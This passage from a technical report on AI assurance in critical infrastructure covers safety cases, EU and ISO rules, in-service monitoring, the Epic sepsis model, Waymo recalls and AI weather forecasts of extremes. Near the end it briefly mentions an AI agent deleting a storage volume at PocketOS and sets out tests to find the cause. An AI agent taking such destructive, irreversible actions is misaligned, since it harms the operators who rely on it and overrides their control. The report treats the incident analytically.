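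For each piece of evidence, a reviewer can ask whether it would have looked different if the claim were false. Results from thirty thousand hours of mild weather would look the same whether or not the forecaster fails in extreme cold, so they don't help settle that question. The test with the cold days removed from the training data is more useful, because a model that extrapolates badly would probably have done badly on it. The reviewer should not be one of the developers, who chose the evidence and want the system approved.

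People can write a safety case without looking for the danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its safety case had missed the key hazards. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown safely for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

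### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats some systems as high-risk, including safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Article 10 requires the data for training and testing a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for its intended purpose. Developers must also consider where and in what setting people will use the system, and identify gaps in the data and ways to address them. Under this article, a regulator could fairly object to the use of records from ten dry years for a town that has severe storms.

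The Act is less demanding about objectives. Developers must document what the system is designed to optimise, assess foreseeable risks, and test it against metrics they chose beforehand, but they define its intended purpose themselves. The pumping station's developers could accurately document that their controller minimises the electricity bill, and only the risk assessment might reveal that this is the wrong goal.

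These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Its preamble says that technical standards and national arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the European Commission wanted the start date to depend on whether standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council of member states insisted on fixed dates. The duties could therefore start before the standards are finished.

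There is also an exemption for existing designs. If a supplier has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the duties start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, unless the design changes significantly. Correcting a poor objective might count as a significant change, which would give the supplier a reason not to correct it.

The amended law also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience, unless their failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The pump controller's supplier might describe it as an optimiser, but it should still qualify as a safety component because a failure could flood the streets. The status of a demand forecaster is less clear, since a bad forecast endangers people only if reserves and operators fail to make up for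 it.

This wording fits gaps in training data better than misspecified goals. A controller that minimises electricity use exactly as designed has not obviously malfunctioned, even if the streets flood. But a court might well read the law more broadly.

### Standards for road vehicles

Most of the AI Act's duties do not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU safety rules. Carmakers also use two international standards that are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

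ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. A coverage gap is often a hazardous scenario that the manufacturer doesn't know about. The manufacturer has to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

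The standard also covers incomplete or mistaken specifications of what the car should do. Waymo's design for confirmation requests at dark traffic signals would probably count as an insufficient specification, because it did not allow for a large power cut.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. Developers have to derive the AI's safety requirements from those for the whole vehicle, specify what the data sets must contain, and analyse how gaps in them could cause harm. They then write an assurance argument, which is much like a safety case. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO reviews after three years and can keep for at most six.

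### Guidance for industrial systems

Power stations and waterworks have no equivalent of these vehicle standards. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) notes that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office and business computing. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this voluntary guidance with other agencies from the US and six allied countries. It covers AI in operational technology, which is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes.

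The guidance warns that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in data and that doing so requires the knowledge of people who operate the equipment. It recommends testing first on separate infrastructure, then with realistic hardware, and only then in live operation. Operators should know the conditions in which the system can fail, set thresholds for returning to a method without AI, and ask whether an established method would do the job just as well. According to the guidance, large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

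It leaves the operator to set the objective. In its worked example, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company measures success by 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness.

These measures are proxies and could mislead. A system that postpones repairs could meet the cost target for several years before a generator breaks down. The example's risk statement also covers only premature replacement of equipment, although an unpredicted failure could be much worse. An operator who copies the example should add a limit on missed failures and compare the results over a period long enough to include some failures.

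The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general framework for managing AI risks and is developing a version for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced the work in April. Its examples include plant monitoring systems that detect when conditions move outside "verified regions of validity", and optimisation systems that alert staff when the systems' performance declines. NIST also intends to help operators analyse their requirements and explain them to developers. This could expose a poor objective before training begins, though operators would still have to know what they want.

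| Document | Status in December 2026 | Data gaps | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties for critical infrastructure from December 2027 | Requires representative data and a search for gaps | Requires documentation, but developers define the purpose |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Requires a search for unknown hazardous scenarios | Covers insufficient specifications |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary and provisional | Requires analysis of gaps in data sets | Derives the AI's requirements from the vehicle's |
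| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Warns about edge cases and recommends fallback thresholds | Leaves goals and measures to operators |
| NIST profile | In development since April 2026 | Expected to cover testing and regions of validity | Expected to help operators state requirements |

The vehicle standards do the most to make developers question the system's objective. A utility could borrow their approach by asking a supplier to list situations in which the system would meet its specification and still cause harm.

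### Whether to require more

In a Carnegie study, Pendleton and colleagues argue that the United States should act while changes are still affordable and before AI becomes harder to remove from its infrastructure. They propose that governments and companies apply established practices for making new technology resilient. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

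Two of their observations make this more urgent. They expect AI to replace staff gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene, so a manual fallback that works today may not work in ten years. AI also depends on the power, water and communications it helps to manage, so a blackout could disable the system a utility needs to restore power. A safety case should cover what happens then.

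The main argument against heavier requirements is that delay can also cause harm. The National Academies' report finds that combining machine learning with infrastructure is "a major step forward", and it cites a 2021 assessment by civil engineers that graded US infrastructure C−. If the existing equipment and methods are poor, it is not safer to keep using them while a better system waits for approval.

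Suppose the current method fails once in 2,000 hours and its replacement would fail once in 100,000. If a regulator requires 30,000 hours without a failure before the replacement enters service, the current method will fail about 15 times during the wait, while the replacement would probably not have failed. Showing that the replacement is no worse than the current method takes 6,000 hours without a failure, or about eight months. A regulator could allow limited use at that point and require more evidence before wider use.

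Heavier requirements would also be hardest on small operators. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) report in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* on a workshop with people from government, research and five infrastructure sectors. They found that operators differed widely in money, staff and data, and that many organisations did not know how to apply NIST's AI framework alongside its cybersecurity one. One participant described responsibility for AI risk as a "hot potato" passed among executives. Microsoft, which sells AI, paid for the workshop, but the EU's experience with late standards supports the concern that rules can arrive before organisations know how to follow them.

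These arguments support making the test shorter more than making it easier. Six thousand hours of mild weather provide no better evidence about storms than 30,000 do, and a wrong definition of failure makes either test useless. A small utility may be unable to build its own storm simulator, but Crichton and colleagues recommend that operators help each other more, including with vetting products. Several utilities could share the cost of a set of severe-weather tests, and each could then weight the results by its own climate and the harm a failure would do to its customers.

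## Monitoring in service and checking that a correction worked

Conditions keep changing after a system enters service, and every update changes its software, so evidence gathered before approval gets weaker with time. Operators need measurements that reveal new faults and a way to tell whether a repair removed them.

### What to watch

Operators can monitor what goes into a system, what comes out, what happens afterwards, and whether the service still does what they want. The measurements at the pumping station could be as follows.

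| What to watch | Example | When the operator knows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Rain forecasts outside the training range | At once | Newly paved fields that make the same rain fill the basin faster |
| Outputs | Share of days on which the controller holds the water at 3 metres | At once | A decision that was wrong from the start and never changes |
| Outcomes | Highest water level each day, compared with the simulator's prediction | Next day | Harm that nobody measures |
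| Operators' goal | Electricity and flood damage together | Perhaps years later, after a flood | Little, but it arrives too late |

The loss function alone would be useless here, because it stays at €100 a day even when the town floods.

Near misses are useful to monitor because they are more common than disasters. Suppose a moderate storm raises the water in the basin by 0.8 metres. If the controller started with the water at 3 metres, it peaks 0.2 metres below the streets. Nothing floods and the bill is normal, but an engineer who saw that peak would ask what a bigger storm would do.

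### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Operators can't fully score a model that predicts a patient's medical spending over the next year until the year ends and insurers settle the bills. If settling takes three months, a fault present on the first day can go unnoticed for 15 months. Until then, operators can compare the first three months of spending with the usual pattern, but this gives only an early hint.

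A system in service can change the outcomes used to check it. If a model warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a doctor may give antibiotics early and prevent it. The correct warning then looks like a false alarm in the records. A hospital can avoid this problem by running the model for a few months before anyone sees its warnings. It can then introduce the warnings ward by ward and compare patients' results between wards that have them and wards that don't yet.

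Random inspections, like those described earlier for water pipes, are usually the only way to learn the outcomes of cases the system never flags, so they need to continue for as long as the system runs.

### A cumulative-sum alarm

An alarm that responds to any single bad day will go off too often, while a monthly average reacts slowly. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from day to day:

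S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + e − k)

Here e is today's error and k is an allowance for ordinary error. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h.

Suppose a demand forecaster normally has a daily error of about 1%, and its operator wants to know if the error rises to 4%. A common choice for k is halfway between the two, 2.5, and the operator sets h at 5. On an ordinary day e − k is −1.5, so the sum stays at zero. If the error then jumps to 5%, the sum is 2.5 on the first day and 5 on the second, which triggers the alarm.

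An isolated error of 6% raises the sum to 3.5, and three ordinary days bring it back to zero. A lasting error of 3.5% triggers the alarm on the fifth day, but one that settles at 2.4% never triggers it, although that is more than twice the normal level. The alarm is also too slow for short emergencies. With PJM's errors during Winter Storm Elliott, it would have gone off only after the second day.

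The operator should keep separate sums for forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low, so that the more harmful kind of error can have a lower threshold.

### What false alarms cost

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. The table gives standard results for a two-sided CUSUM applied to daily errors that are independent and normally distributed. The threshold is measured in standard deviations of the error, and the allowance is half a standard deviation.

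| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 days | 8.4 days |
| 5 | 465 days | 10.4 days |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 delays detection by two days and cuts false alarms by almost two-thirds, to about one every 465 days for each forecast. A utility with 200 such forecasts, one for each substation, would still get about 157 false alarms a year. If each takes an engineer half a day to investigate, that is nearly 80 working days. If the utility has 50 real changes a year, three alarms in four will be false, and engineers may start to dismiss alarms.

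Real forecast errors are not independent. A heatwave can bias the forecast in the same direction for a week, so false alarms will be more common than the table shows. Operators can estimate the true rate by running the alarm on data from several past years.

The cost of responding to an alarm matters as much as the number of alarms. The pumping station can use a sensitive alarm because a false one costs only €20. An operator with an expensive fallback, such as a taxi company, could use a low threshold for checking the sensors and data and a higher one for restricting the service.

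### Demand forecasts in the 2020 lockdowns

When governments closed businesses and told people to stay at home in spring 2020, electricity demand fell and its daily pattern changed. The weather and the calendar looked normal, so monitoring those inputs would not have detected the change.

*Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) reports that California's day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand were too high by 1.28% in April 2019 and by 5.39% in April 2020. By April 2020, people had been staying at home for a month, and the error was larger despite manual adjustments to the algorithms. Germany's forecasts went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high, so an operator who tracked only the size of the error would have thought that they had improved.

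French forecasts went wrong by a similar amount. The average error at EDF, the country's main electricity supplier, rose from its normal level of about 1% to about 5% in the first few weeks of lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, EDF researchers Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) then tested ways for the model to correct itself.

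EDF's model adds up separate effects of temperature, time of year, type of day and recent demand. One of the methods keeps the shape of each effect but multiplies it by a coefficient that can change:

forecast = θ₀ + θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …

After each new observation, a procedure called a Kalman filter adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error. The more uncertain the coefficients are estimated to be, the larger the adjustment. If each day's correction removes a tenth of the remaining error, about half is left after a week. Removing half each day reaches that level in one day, but the forecast will also follow random fluctuations. The researchers therefore raised the uncertainty sharply at the start of lockdown, so that the filter adjusted quickly just when the old coefficients had become unreliable.

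Another method, fine-tuning, adjusts the whole model slightly to fit data from recent days. The researchers also tried transferring the changes seen in Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. The table shows average percentage errors.

| Method | 1 September to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
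| Kalman filter, told when lockdown began | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned model | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Correction from Italy only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mix of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The mix gives more weight to methods that have recently improved the combined forecast. Treating every day as a Saturday was the worst single method in the first month, but adding it to the mix cut the error from 3.01% to 2.54% because its forecasts were too low while most of the others were too high. The Italian correction was the best of three methods compared on the first two days, before there was much French data, but it became harmful when Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand.

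These results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in service. The tests used observed temperatures, whereas a real forecaster has only a weather forecast, and the researchers designed the methods knowing what had happened. The filter also did better when given the date of the break, which a person had to supply.

Chen and colleagues instead added a missing input, Apple and Google data on how much people were driving and taking public transport. They trained one neural network on several regions together because no single region had many weeks of lockdown. They report errors less than a third as large as those of conventional methods. This approach depends on someone realising which input is missing.

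Adaptive forecasting has since done well outside lockdown conditions. In 2021 de Vilmarest and Goude used a similar combination of filters and mixing to win an international competition on forecasting demand after the first lockdowns. Operators still rely on people too, as when PJM staff adjusted the models' forecasts by hand in 2022. Automatic adaptation suits changes that last for weeks, because a two-day storm ends before the model has learned much from it. The model can also learn from a broken meter as readily as from a real change, so operators should monitor the coefficients and keep the original model for comparison.

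### The Epic sepsis model

Many American hospitals keep their records in software from Epic, which also supplied a model that warns of sepsis. Hospitals had used the model for years before Wong and colleagues (2021) published the best-known independent test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

The researchers studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis from clinical criteria and diagnoses, then compared the results with the scores the model had produced beforehand. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%.

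At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model gave a warning in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, about one in eight. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of all sepsis cases. It also added little to what doctors had already noticed, because only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly.

The AUC, a common overall measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

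The label accounts for part of the gap. Epic had defined sepsis by when doctors billed for treating it, so the model learned to predict what doctors were already doing. A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), reported an AUC of 0.87 using scores from the whole stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when the researchers used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to roughly 0.5 when they used only scores from before the first signs that a doctor suspected it, such as an order for a blood culture. The model could recognise patients whom doctors were already treating for sepsis, but hospitals buy such a model to find patients whose sepsis doctors have not yet noticed.

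The model's accuracy also depends on the hospital's patients. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Lyons and colleagues (2023) later compared nine hospitals in one network and found AUCs from about 0.55 to 0.73. The model tended to do worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other illnesses. The label and the threshold were the same everywhere, so the differences came from the patients and how each hospital treated and recorded them. A cancer centre could not have used a single validation figure from the supplier to predict how well the model would work there.

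The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the mix of patients at every hospital. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that daily sepsis warnings rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who triggered a warning rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan switched its warnings off in April 2020. Hospitals could detect that something had changed by counting warnings per patient, without waiting for outcomes.

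Epic released a revised version in 2022. It uses a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and depends less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and Epic recommends training it on each hospital's own records. These changes address the label and the population. A hospital should still repeat the test itself and count only warnings that came before a doctor suspected sepsis, because a score for the whole stay would include later warnings and could again look excellent.

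### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while children were still boarding or getting off. The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October after a media report about a car in Atlanta. NHTSA noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and considered other similar incidents likely (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

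Waymo's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains the cause. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from delaying buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on because the software classified it as being in the bus's way. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

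Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such cases, and they installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

The incidents continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, including one on 12 January. Five had occurred between 5 and 20 November, according to a memo quoted in the article, so some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the correction yet.

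The January case had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, the car stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers. The correction could have worked as designed and still not have prevented this.

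In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". It also reports that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

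### Did the rate fall?

NHTSA's finding shows that the problem continued, but not whether it became rarer. Suppose a fleet had 10 incidents in 10 million miles before a correction and 15 in 30 million miles after it. Although 60% of the incidents came after the correction, the rate halved from 1 to 0.5 per million miles.

Even that halving could be luck. If the correction had done nothing, each of the 25 incidents would have had a 75% chance of falling in the later period, because 75% of the miles were driven then. The chance of 15 or fewer falling there would be about 7%, so these invented figures are encouraging but not conclusive.

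Waymo's real mileage also makes the comparison uneven. The faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, about nine weeks before the last car received the correction. Nearly a year then passed before the query. At a steady two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 18 million miles in the first period and 100 million in the second. If the incident rate had not changed, about 85% of the incidents would have come after the correction. If only a bare majority did, the rate fell considerably. This check is rough because the exact period NHTSA counted is not public.

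Miles are also a poor denominator. Cars meet stopped school buses on school days, in certain neighbourhoods and at certain hours, so the operator should measure violations per encounter. Waymo's figure of no citations since March has the same weakness, because that period includes the summer holidays. It also omits violations that no camera or police officer recorded. Having no citations is better than having some, but parents care about whether the cars stay stopped, and citations measure that only indirectly.

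The recall query is meant to determine whether the remedy was adequate. A correction that halves the number of cars driving past children might not be, because the remaining rate may still be too high.

### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

Waymo filed two more recalls in November 2026, and both seem to address gaps that became apparent only in service. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

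One recall concerns Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. Eight incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. Waymo had no remedy ready, so it took its cars off freeways nationwide after California's ban. Paoletto reports that the state also cited a case in which a Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

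The other recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer from view. Officers directing traffic and vehicles that block the view are both fairly common, but the danger arose when the two occurred together. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

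The freeway recall followed an earlier correction. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars had driven into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, including seven cars on one day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars either failing to recognise the zones or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated its software in June, made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, and returned to the freeways. It is not yet public whether the autumn incidents had the same causes, but the June correction had not made the cars safe around closed lanes in general.

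Seven cars in one construction zone also count as closer to one trial than to seven, because they all faced the same layout. A test at only the Phoenix and Bay Area sites could have shown that the cars now avoided those layouts, but it would have given little evidence about how they would handle a different arrangement of cones. The test needed many different closures, including unannounced ones.

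### Testing a correction

Before installing a correction, an operator should decide how to judge whether it worked. For the school buses, the measure could be the share of encounters with a stopped bus in which the car moves off too early, whatever the cause. Counting only failures with the cause named in the recall would have excluded the remote assistant's mistake.

Engineers can begin by replaying the recorded incidents with the new software. A correction should at least pass these replays, because its developers had the same recordings. The engineers should then vary the direction of approach, the position of the bus and what the car's sensors can detect. They should also withhold some incidents from the developers for a final check.

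They also have to look for the opposite mistake. A car that will never move off near a school bus won't pass one illegally, but it might block an ambulance or stay in the road after the bus has left.

Comparing periods before and after the correction gives weak evidence, as the invented figures show. Having both versions drive during the same period would give better evidence, but it would leave faulty cars driving near schools. Instead, the new version can drive while the old one processes the same sensor data without controlling the car. If the old version would have moved off too early at 20 of 10,000 buses, and the new one does so at 1, the difference can't be due to the season or the route. This works for a single decision to stay or go, but less well for a long manoeuvre, because the old version would have put the car somewhere else.

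By the rule of three, a fleet that meets 1,000 stopped school buses each school day would need to go six weeks without a failure to show that its cars move off too early in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. Until then, the operator can restrict the times, places or conditions in which the cars drive. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and 3 to 7 pm on school days, but Waymo disagreed.

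The recorded incidents should stay in the test set permanently, because a later update could bring an old fault back. Waymo's cars had a feature that did no known harm around school buses until an update to another part of the software changed the cars' predictions.

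## Finding out which fault caused a failure

A correction can fail because it repairs the wrong fault. If a pump controller floods a town because its loss function ignores floods, adding storm records to its training data won't help, while a better loss function probably won't help a controller that learned only from dry years. To tell the two faults apart, an investigator can ask whether the failure would still have happened if the developers had changed only the data or only the loss function.

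### Ruling out other causes

The first step is to replay the recorded inputs through the exact version of the software that was running. If the replay gives a different output, the cause is probably outside the trained model, such as a delayed message or an operator's override. If the output is the same, the next step is to check whether the inputs were correct. For example, a pump controller that received the previous day's rain forecast may have responded correctly to out-of-date information.

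The AI system's output may also have made no difference to the harm. To check, the investigator can replace the output with what a simple rule or an experienced operator would have chosen, and work out whether the harm would still have occurred. During Winter Storm Elliott, the demand forecasts were badly wrong, but according to FERC and NERC, better forecasts could not have made up for the generators that failed.

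Some failures are bad luck. If a forecaster gives a flood a 10% chance and the flood comes, the forecast may still have been good. One event can't show whether it was, so the investigator has to collect all the forecasts of about 10% and check whether floods followed roughly one in ten of them.

### Testing the data and the objective

If these checks rule out causes outside the trained system, the investigator can run two tests. To test the data, developers retrain the system with the same objective and more cases like the one in which it failed, then replay the incident. To test the objective, they retrain the system on the original data with an objective that accounts for what the operators care about, then replay the incident again. If neither change prevents the failure, they make both together.

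| More data alone | Better objective alone | Both changes | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents the failure | Fails again | Not needed | Coverage gap |
| Fails again | Prevents the failure | Not needed | Misspecified objective |
| Prevents the failure | Prevents the failure | Not needed | Both faults contributed, and either repair would have been enough |
| Fails again | Fails again | Prevents the failure | Both faults, and the system needs both repairs |
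| Fails again | Fails again | Fails again | Something else |

The original pump controller needs both repairs, but in other cases either one would be enough. Suppose a model that forecasts electricity demand has few cold days in its records. It predicts 100 GW, its estimate of the mean, and demand reaches 104 GW. Adding more cold days might have raised the forecast to 104 GW. Training the model on the same records to forecast the 90% quantile instead of the mean might have given 105.1 GW. In such a case the operator can choose the cheaper repair, though making both is safer.

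The tests are easy to get wrong. The added data should not include the incident, because the model could memorise it. The better objective should be one the operators would have accepted before the failure, since anyone can later write an objective that forbids one particular accident. The objective must also work in normal conditions, because a controller that never lets water into the basin would pass the replay but be useless in practice.

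Training involves random numbers, so developers should retrain several copies for each test. Suppose 18 of 20 copies of the original system fail in the replay, compared with 17 of 20 trained on more data and 2 of 20 trained with a better objective. The objective is then the main cause, and the difference between 18 and 17 could easily be chance. If the figures were 18, 11 and 9, each fault would explain part of the problem.

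Many operators buy their models and can't retrain them. They can sometimes compare existing models that differ mainly in their data or mainly in their objective, although such models usually differ in other ways too. With an AI agent, an engineer can restore a copy of the system to its state before the incident and run the task again. For a deletion like the one at PocketOS, the engineer could add "treat everything else as live" to the instruction in one set of runs. In another set, the engineer could keep the old instruction but label the volume as live. If the label alone prevents the deletion, the agent lacked information. If the agent reads the label and still deletes the volume, the instruction or the agent's training is at fault.

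### AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

Researchers disagree about why some AI weather models underestimate record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The answer matters to anyone who issues heat warnings or schedules power stations, because a gap in the training data and a misspecified objective would need different fixes.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They divided the world's land into a fine grid and defined a record as any temperature or wind speed beyond the local extreme for that calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied most of the models' training data. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in the data for 2020, although a single heatwave can produce thousands of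 heat records.

The comparison was with HRES, a high-resolution forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) calculates from physical laws. The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all days, but on the records HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made). The AI models predicted too few records. Their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

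Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme value in the training data. If they are right, the failure came from a gap in what the training data covered.

### Why a perfect forecast of the mean misses records

These AI models are deterministic, which means they give one number for each place and time. Developers typically train such models on squared error, so the number is an estimate of the mean.

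Suppose that, given everything a forecaster could know, the temperature on a certain afternoon follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and that the local record is 40°C. The record is one standard deviation above the mean, so the chance of breaking it is 16%. A model that perfectly forecasts the mean will predict 38°C on every such day and never predict a record. The table shows the effect of evaluating forecasts only on the days that turned out hot.

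| Days counted | Share of all such days | Average actual temperature | Average error of the 38°C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0°C | 0 |
| Above 40°C | 16% | 41.1°C | −3.1°C |
| Above 41°C | 6.7% | 41.9°C | −3.9°C |
| Above 42°C | 2.3% | 42.7°C | −4.7°C |

The shortfall grows steadily with the margin, much as Zhang and colleagues found, even though this forecaster has no cap and knows the distribution exactly. More data therefore can't remove the shortfall, and the forecast fails the data test. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that an ideal mean forecast is too low, on average, for outcomes selected because they exceeded a threshold. For fixed forecast information, raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall.

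A mean forecast can still show a record when one is likely. If the existing record were 40°C and the mean were 42°C, the forecast would be 2°C above the record. The AI models forecast some records correctly but missed many of the less predictable ones.

This argument explains the AI models' errors better than it explains the success of HRES. HRES is a single run of a physical model, so it resembles one random draw from the distribution more than the distribution's mean. Random draws would exceed 40°C on 16% of these days, which may be why HRES predicted about the right number of records. But draws unrelated to what happened would also average 38°C on the record days, falling short by the same 3.1°C and with a larger squared error. HRES's forecasts must therefore have contained some information about which days would break records, or the comparison must have favoured HRES.

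For temperature, the choice of reference data matters a great deal, because nobody has a perfect measurement of the weather at every point on a grid. The AI models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, while HRES starts from ECMWF's operational analysis of current conditions. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring each model against its own reference. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against both references. The table gives the root mean square errors of two-day forecasts for the records that ERA5 shows in 2020.

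| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against ECMWF's analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, the ranking reverses when only the reference changes. For wind, HRES comes first either way.

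Testing models only on observed extremes can favour a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared HRES with an operational version of GraphCast on cases where both forecasts exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check for heat, and which model did better again depended on the reference.

### Testing a better objective for heat records

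The test for a misspecified objective uses the same data but has the model predict something more useful than a mean. For record-breaking events, this is the probability of exceeding the existing record.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, came close to this test without retraining any models. They converted the single-number forecasts of the same three AI models and HRES into probabilities, based on what had happened after each forecast value. For example, a forecast of 38°C might become a 16% chance of more than 40°C. The only constraint was that a higher forecast could not imply a lower range of outcomes.

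After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking was largely the same at record-breaking thresholds. The conversion did not change the networks, so their output already contained much of the information needed to judge the chance of a record. This is good evidence against a simple cap. However, the method fitted the probabilities to the same outcomes it used to score them, so the results show each model's potential rather than its likely performance in service.

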